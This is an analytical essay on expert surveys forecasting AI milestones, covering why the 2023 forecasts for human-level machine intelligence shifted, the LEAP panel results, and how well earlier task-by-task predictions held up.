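A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents' forecasts for full automation were later than their forecasts for HLMI by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but the two sets of questions differ in several ways.

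Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this probably explains just a small part of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. In 2023 the aggregate forecast for full automation was 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116, which implies roughly 16 percent by 2047, compared with 50 percent for HLMI. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a two in three chance that something would derail science within 24 years.

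The order of the questions is a better candidate for explaining why respondents expect full automation later than HLMI. Before dating full automation, respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name and date an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Anyone who has just said that a certain job won't be automated until 2120 can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. People who answer the HLMI question don't have to consider the hardest case. The preprint suggests two further possibilities. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may estimate when machines will be adopted, although the question asks only when automation will be feasible.

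The organisers also made a rough third estimate by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extrapolating each answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because human-level performance in most research areas is not the same as human-level performance at every task.

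### How big was the jump?

The forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier and the one for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the expected waits shrank by nearly equal proportions. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37 percent, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, or 35 percent. The same proportional change moves a more distant date by more years.

The aggregate forecasts for HLMI roughly fit the model of a constant yearly chance used earlier to explain slipping dates. With a median wait of 24 years, that model implies an 11 percent probability within four years, and the 2023 respondents gave 10 percent. Under this model, the yearly chance was about 1.5 percent in 2016, 1.8 percent in 2022 and 2.8 percent in 2023. The 2022 respondents would then have given HLMI about a 37 percent chance of arriving by 2047, while the 2023 respondents gave it 50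 percent. An increase of 13 percentage points is large for one year, but important news could justify it without breaking the rule that revisions should be unpredictable.

Forecasts had also shifted before the jump, although the date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. If respondents had kept assuming the same constant yearly chance of HLMI, six years without it would have pushed the date to 2067, so they had shortened the expected wait by seven years.

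### Did different people answer?

The 2023 survey included authors from four venues that the earlier surveys had left out. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers of authors from the old and new venues, and found that their HLMI dates differed by a quarter of a year and their dates for full automation by about six years. Authors who had published only in the added venues made up 42 percent of those who opened the survey, so including them moved the HLMI date by about a month and accounted for less than three years of the 48-year shift in the date for full automation.

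The mix of NeurIPS and ICML authors could still have changed, since each survey had a new cohort of them. But the aggregate is an average of probabilities, so if a third of the 2023 respondents were of a kind absent in 2022, and everyone else still gave HLMI a 37 percent chance by 2047, the newcomers would have to give it 76 percent to bring the average up to 50.

Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A 20-percentage-point rise in that group's share of respondents between 2022 and 2023 would have made the average date about two years earlier.

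Differences in who chose to reply are harder to rule out, because people excited by AI news may have been more likely to take part in late 2023. The invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and just 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it does not show whether the 2022 respondents had thought about the question less.

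The cleanest test would compare the same people's answers in both years. Many researchers have taken the survey more than once, but Grace and colleagues compare only whole samples. Zhang and colleagues followed individuals over an earlier interval. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to 2016 answers. Those 49 gave HLMI an even chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. That is a 14-year delay over about three and a third years, or a slippage rate of 4.2, but with so few people the delay was not statistically significant.

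Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new respondents in 2019, and their date was 2060, only two years later than the 2016 date under the same method. The new respondents were asked about an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Because both the people and the question changed, and either change could have hidden a delay like the one among the 49, the close dates don't establish that opinion was stable. The answers from the 49 give no sign that researchers were growing more optimistic before 2022, though 49 people are too few to show the opposite.

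### New results or a new mood?

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Respondents to the next survey, in October 2023, had seen both. But the same months brought two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI and the first moves to regulate it, so the timing is as consistent with enthusiasm changing the forecasts as with new evidence changing them. ChatGPT was also less of a surprise to specialists than to the public, because OpenAI had offered developers a related model, GPT-3, since 2020. GPT-4 is more likely to have been new evidence for them.

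The forecasts for individual tasks are more useful, because new results in language should bring forward the language tasks, while a general change in mood should bring forward all of them. Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Grace and colleagues list the change in expected wait for each task among respondents who were given fixed probabilities. The averages below are calculated from their list.

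| Forecast | Average fall in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| 12 tasks in language, speech and simple programming | 2.7 years |
| 7 games, from Go to poker | 0.8 years |
| 3 tasks for physical robots | 1.3 years |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years |
| HLMI | 12.5 years |

About fifteen months passed between the surveys, so a forecast date stayed the same if the expected wait shrank by 1.25 years. The dates for games and robots did not move earlier, while those for language tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. The largest change was for writing a bestseller, where the wait fell by six years. The wait for AI that routinely proves publishable mathematical theorems did not change, and the wait for working out the physical laws of a virtual world grew by three and a half years. General excitement should have moved more of these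 forecasts earlier.

Most of these 32 changes are small enough to be chance. Only seven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Five of the seven were for language tasks. Another was for a robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres, so unless that result was a fluke, progress in language does not fully explain the changes.

New evidence explains the forecasts for individual occupations less well. The forecast date for automating surgeons' work moved almost six years earlier in those fifteen months, without any obvious breakthrough in surgery. The date for truck drivers did not move, although their work is much closer to what driverless cars already did. Respondents may have reasoned that better language models speed up research in general and so bring every distant goal nearer, which would also explain why the date for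 AI researchers moved most. That inference is reasonable, but the surveys contain no direct evidence for it, and someone caught up in a boom would think the same way.

Other answers give little sign of a change in mood, as researchers' views of AI's consequences did not become noticeably more dramatic. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, after the open letters. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI stayed at 10 percent, the same as in 2016.

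Experts may also have reacted late to evidence they already had, as economic forecasters do, and there is a hint of this in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The 2019 respondents predicted earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 specific milestones, including a date 29 years earlier for winning a university mathematics competition, yet the HLMI date hardly moved. Individuals' milestone forecasts were not significantly correlated with their HLMI forecasts.

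But the evidence for this early optimism depends on the method. Comparing 2016 with the 2022 and 2023 waves, Grace and colleagues found that forecast dates had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier for three, the same pattern as in the Japanese surveys. The two findings can conflict because forecast dates depend on how the answers are combined. For example, the 2016 forecast for AI writing a bestseller was 2049 under one method and 2059 under another.

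New results are the best explanation for the changes in the language tasks. For HLMI, the surveys rule out a change of venue as the cause and make a change of respondents unlikely, but they don't show whether researchers drew a sound inference from the new results or were swayed by excitement. Enthusiasm should fade if later results disappoint, so the next surveys would help distinguish the two.

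### Asking the same people again

Since 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people every month. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it as a three-year project that tracks forecasts by experts, the public, and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, recruited computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. LEAP's forecasts do not continue the earlier series, because its experts are prominent people from several fields and the earlier surveys sampled machine learning authors.

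The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. That wave repeated a question from the first, in the summer of 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of human beings at 10. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered in both waves.

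| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These shifts cannot be explained by a change in who answered, and with 264 experts and superforecasters they are probably not due to chance. About a quarter of participants moved by more than a full level, which implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If 200 of the 264 were experts, the standard error of their average change was about 0.06, and the actual average change was three times as large.

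The averages hide considerable disagreement about what the nine months between surveys meant. Among all participants, 15 percent moved up by more than a level and 11 percent moved down by more than a level. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the movement must also come from people answering a hard question slightly differently each time.

The public's small change counts against publicity as the main cause, because people who follow AI mostly through the news should be the most exposed to it. The superforecasters' larger change could be a response to evidence, but it also brought them almost exactly to the experts' 2025 position. The institute publishes the results of each wave, so panelists can see what the others think before they answer again, as in the second round of a Delphi survey.

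The eighth wave also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

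The LEAP experts' date of 2050 for AGI is not directly comparable to the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. But its date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts thought only 80 percent likely. Without that condition, their answers give a 50 percent chance of AGI by about 2057. That is roughly ten years later than the 2023 date, even though LEAP's target is easier and its experts had seen more than two years of further progress, so they are evidently more cautious than the machine learning researchers were. Because the two panels had such different members, this comparison cannot tell us whether anyone changed their mind.

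LEAP's questions can also mislead in a way the older surveys avoid. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, gave the average expert's chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030 as 23 percent. A reader pointed out that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert could expect a quarter of the panel to say so and still be sure that those panelists would be wrong. The institute later changed its report to match the question. The AGI question has the same form, so its dates are partly forecasts of what other experts will accept as AGI.

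LEAP's main advantage over the older series is its timing. In the eighth wave, panelists also forecast a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the institute repeats the question, it can compare what the same people expected before and after that result. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which makes their effects harder to separate.

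## How have earlier forecasts about AI held up?

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for HLMI, but since 2016 the surveys of AI researchers have also covered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. AI reached milestones in mathematics and software years or decades before researchers expected, and milestones in language usually a few years early. Several forecasts about games and housework were too optimistic, and driving is still only partly automated.

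### The 2016 forecasts, task by task

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years. The table gives forecast dates for some of these tasks and for two occupations in the survey, calculated by adding the published median wait to 2016. The arrival dates, which run up to 2023, come from *Through a Glass Darkly* by the essayist Alexander, who drew on three judges. "Early" means that AI could do the task before the forecast date.

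| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 4 late |
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 early |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1 late |
| Simple programs in the language Python | 2024 | 2021 | 3 early |
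| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023–25, disputed | Within about 1 |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022, disputed | 2 early |
| A school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023, disputed | 3 early |
| Truck driving | 2027 | Partial | Not due |
| A best-selling novel or story | 2049 | Unresolved | Not due |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, inferred | 25 early |
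| Surgery | 2053 | Not achieved | Not due |
| Routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026, disputed | 33 early |

How accurate the essay forecast looks depends on how the responses are summarized. Alexander admires the 2016 panel for putting essays in 2023, exactly the right year. But 2023 is the median among respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance. The published figure, 2026, also includes respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and by that figure the panel was three years too cautious.

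Judging whether AI has achieved a task is also difficult. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the same 32 tasks in February 2023. The grades matched Alexander's for the 2016 survey except on the essay, which Levermore marked as not yet done. Alexander counted speech transcription as achieved in scoring the 2016 survey but not the 2022 one.

Both marked translation as not yet done in 2023. Current language models translate most kinds of text between major languages at least as well as a fluent amateur, but there is no agreed date for when they first did so.

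The Putnam date is an inference from AI's gold-medal-level result in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The two contests differ, but a laboratory that could win gold at the Olympiad could very probably have matched the best Putnam students within a year, which is enough to count as "feasible".

The best-seller milestone may never have a clear date, because the task is to write a story good enough to reach the *New York Times* list, and good books often miss it. People can also meet a milestone in a way that nobody intended. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from Second Thoughts, uses the example of the first published fiction by an AI. Read literally, that milestone was met in 1984, with a book by a program called Racter.

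### How to score an unfinished record

If researchers correctly forecast a median of 20 years for each of 100 tasks, and each task has a constant yearly chance of arriving, as assumed earlier for Japan's topics, about 29 will have arrived after ten years, all of them early. Averaging the errors on those 29 tasks would make the researchers look too cautious, even though their forecasts were correct. The bias in Japan's repeated topics is in the opposite direction.

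Tasks that are not yet due cannot count as misses. A fairer test is to take only the tasks whose median forecast dates have passed and count how many AI achieved by those dates. For well-calibrated forecasters, that should be about half.

By Alexander's figures, nine of the 2016 tasks had median forecast dates before 2023, and AI mastered only poker on time. Grouping unfamiliar images came half a year late, and sorting long lists and answering factual questions each came a year late. AI had not mastered the other five by mid-2023. If each task independently had an even chance of being on time, a result this poor would occur about one time in fifty.

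By contrast, AI achieved six of the more distant tasks, including Python programming and answering open-ended questions, earlier than forecast. The 2016 panel was too optimistic about near-term tasks and too cautious about more distant ones, although Alexander's conclusion that it had no consistent bias is true of the total.

The evidence that experts were too optimistic about the near tasks is weaker than the count implies, because three of the five missing tasks were video games. Alexander and Levermore could count only results that laboratories had made public, but a task can be "feasible" even if nobody wanted to try it. A laboratory might have been able to master Angry Birds in 2020 but chosen to work on something else.

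### The Brier score

Another way to use every task is to compare the probability that forecasters gave it with what happened. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaging the squares. For *n* forecasts,

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

where p is the probability and o the outcome. Lower is better. In Levermore's scoring, the 2016 panel gave AI a 90 percent chance of mastering poker by early 2023, and it did, so that forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The panel gave Angry Birds 50 percent, and it did not happen, so that one scores 0.25. Answering 50 percent to everything always gives 0.25.

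Levermore's score for all 32 tasks was 0.21. The panel had expected about nine of them to arrive by then, and ten did. When Levermore multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the panel had judged the general pace about right. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the panel also had some idea of which tasks were easier, although Levermore tried only one shuffle.

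The panel's score of 0.21 is less impressive given that assigning every task the same 31 percent chance would also have scored 0.21. Choosing 31 percent would have required knowing in hindsight that ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so the panel deserves credit for getting the total nearly right. But its judgments about individual tasks added almost nothing to the score, because the good ones only made up for the bad ones.

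The score is also rough. Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents had been asked about, so a task given a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten was treated as having a 10 percent chance after five and a half years. Changing the verdicts on two tasks moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Interpolating between the median answers that Levermore lists gives an expected total of about 18 or 19 of the 32 tasks by mid-2026, ten years after the survey. Alexander had credited AI with 11 by 2023, and the Putnam, translation and publishable theorems would bring the total to 14. It seems quite likely that AI can also do the four or five more needed to match the forecast, since the remaining tasks include reading a passage aloud like an actor and imitating a particular singer. The panel may therefore have been right about the overall pace of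 AI, despite its large errors on mathematics.

The other half of the panel estimated the chance of AI achieving each task within ten years, and those forecasts can also be checked in 2026. Their median estimate for AI composing a top-40 song was 27.5 percent, whereas respondents asked when there would be a 50 percent chance said ten years. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that asking for the chance within a fixed number of years produced later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

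Adamczewski found a larger gap in the 2023 data on shop work. Respondents asked about 2043 gave a median 50 percent chance of automation by then. Of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, only about 15 percent chose one after 2043. In 2043, one group's forecasts will probably prove much more accurate than the other's.

### Mathematics and software came early

The 2016 panel expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems in 43 years. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added a harder task, in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents expected AI to be able to do this by 2050, 27 years later.

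On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so whether this fulfils the forecast depends on how one reads its wording about human input. A stricter judge might prefer a result from 2 December, when Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. Even a judge who rejected both cases would have to accept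 that a well-funded laboratory could probably do the task within a year, which is the survey's test, so the forecast was about 24 years too late.

An error of 24 or 33 years partly reflects how uncertain respondents were. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of producing publishable theorems within ten years and a 50 percent chance within fifty, so their arrival in 2026 was about a one-in-ten event by that forecast. The Putnam result was a bigger surprise, because AI reached that milestone about six years before 2031, the date by which the median respondent had given it a 10 percent chance.

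Whether AI can do the theorem task is still arguable, because the task requires AI to routinely choose theorems as well as prove them. Solving a few famous problems that other people posed does not quite qualify.

Respondents in 2023 gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, or download and improve an open language model, with no further help. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both abilities came at least a year or two earlier than forecast.

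Respondents put replicating a machine learning paper 12 years away and producing a new one good enough for a leading conference 19 years away, in 2042. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. A whole paper takes much longer, so neither milestone has clearly been reached, but the 2042 forecast for a new paper already looks too late.

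### Physical work did not

The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040 and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050. AI has since solved such a problem, but no robot can yet wire a house without help.

The forecast dates for AI truck driving have slipped much as they did in Japan. The 2016 panel forecast 2027. In the 2023 results, truck driving ranks between two tasks that respondents put 12 years away, which implies a date of about 2035. The forecast became eight years later in a little more than seven years, a slippage rate of about 1.1. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for surgeons and shop assistants were also later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

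Waymo, the largest driverless car operator in the United States, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

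Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on such roads. A truck driver's job can also include loading, paperwork and dealing with breakdowns, so full automation by 2027 looks unlikely.

Second Thoughts argues that progress on artificial problems, such as chess and the bar exam, has often exceeded expectations, while progress on the real-world problem of driving has consistently fallen short. That was a fair description when the post appeared, around 2023, but the Riemann hypothesis is not an artificial exercise with a known answer. A better dividing line may be how quickly and safely a machine can check whether it has succeeded. A computer can check a proof or run a program millions of times with little risk, whereas a robot that wires a house badly may start a fire.

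This explanation fits the results in hindsight, but no survey respondent gave it as a reason for their dates. It also doesn't account for essays, which AI could write earlier than forecast even though computers can't check them the way they check proofs.

### A tournament with known results

Machine learning researchers may be poor forecasters, and a 2022 tournament allows a comparison with practised ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Answers are now known for 38 of these questions, including four about AI. Three of the four concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerned a gold medal at the mathematical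 olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score for the olympiad is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Over all four results the scores are about 0.82 and 0.58, so both groups would have done much better by answering 50 percent every time. The four surprises were in the same direction and came from the same few years, and anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them, so they are not independent tests.

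The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose even more than the forecasters expected. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

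The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So general optimism about technology cannot explain the errors. The forecasters seem to have expected fast-moving fields to slow down and slow-moving fields to speed up.

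Alexander cites some evidence that AI is harder to predict than other subjects. On the forecasting website Metaculus, predictions beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points over 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or the site may have had fewer users who knew the field.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't make it easier to choose whom to trust about the distant future. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

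### Did the later surveys do better?

A later survey should be more accurate simply because its forecasts cover a shorter period. The table shows scores for forecasts from 2022 and 2023. The 2022 dates are Alexander's medians from one form of the question, while the 2023 dates combine both forms, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

| Survey | Task | Forecast | What happened | Error in years |
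|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Winning at poker | 2027 | 2019 | Already done |
| 2022 | Simple Python programs | 2025 | 2021 | Already done |
| 2022 | School history essay | 2025 | 2023, disputed | 2 early |
| 2022 | Good answers to questions that experts have not settled | 2032 | 2022 | 10 early |
| 2022 | Putnam contest | 2027 | 2025, inferred | 2 early |
| 2022 | Publishable theorems | 2037 | 2026, disputed | 11 early |
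| 2022 | Best-selling novel or story | 2032 | Unresolved | Not due |
| 2023 | Payment website | By 2028 | By 2026 | About 2 early |
| 2023 | Truck driving | About 2035 | Partial | Not due |
| 2023 | Wiring a new house | 2040 | Not achieved | Not due |
| 2023 | Publishable theorems | 2045 | 2026, disputed | 19 early |
| 2023 | A long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | 2026, disputed | 24 early |

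The strangest errors were about things AI could already do. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet respondents in 2022 put that five years away. Some may have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. Alexander checked this with five tasks that the judges thought ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. These questions weren't about existing abilities, but respondents still put the tasks four to ten years away.

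By Alexander's medians for both surveys, the 2016 panel's average error on the same five tasks was 2.8 years, compared with 6.7 for the 2022 panel, which had six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. Six years was therefore a much less accurate estimate in 2022 than in 2016, even though nobody had become worse at forecasting.

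Alexander's comparison of the two surveys only partly fits this explanation, because the forecast date for the median task had slipped three years over six years, a slippage rate of 0.5.

Forecasts about mathematics became much more accurate over the same period. Measured the same way, the error fell from 26 years to 2 for the Putnam and from 40 years to 11 for publishable theorems. The 2022 panel cannot have been reacting to AI's success in these tasks, because it answered that summer, about three years before AI's olympiad gold medal. Optimism was already growing by 2019, when respondents to Zhang and colleagues expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 panel had, including an AI-written best-selling novel by 2034. The 2022 panel seems to have anticipated some of AI's progress in mathematics, though it still underestimated the pace.

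The 2023 changes look more like a reaction to recent news than a forecast. Experts moved their dates for language tasks earlier after ChatGPT, which was sensible but too late to be much of a prediction. Their expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems did not shorten. Japan's experts made a similar mistake about cloning just before Dolly the sheep.
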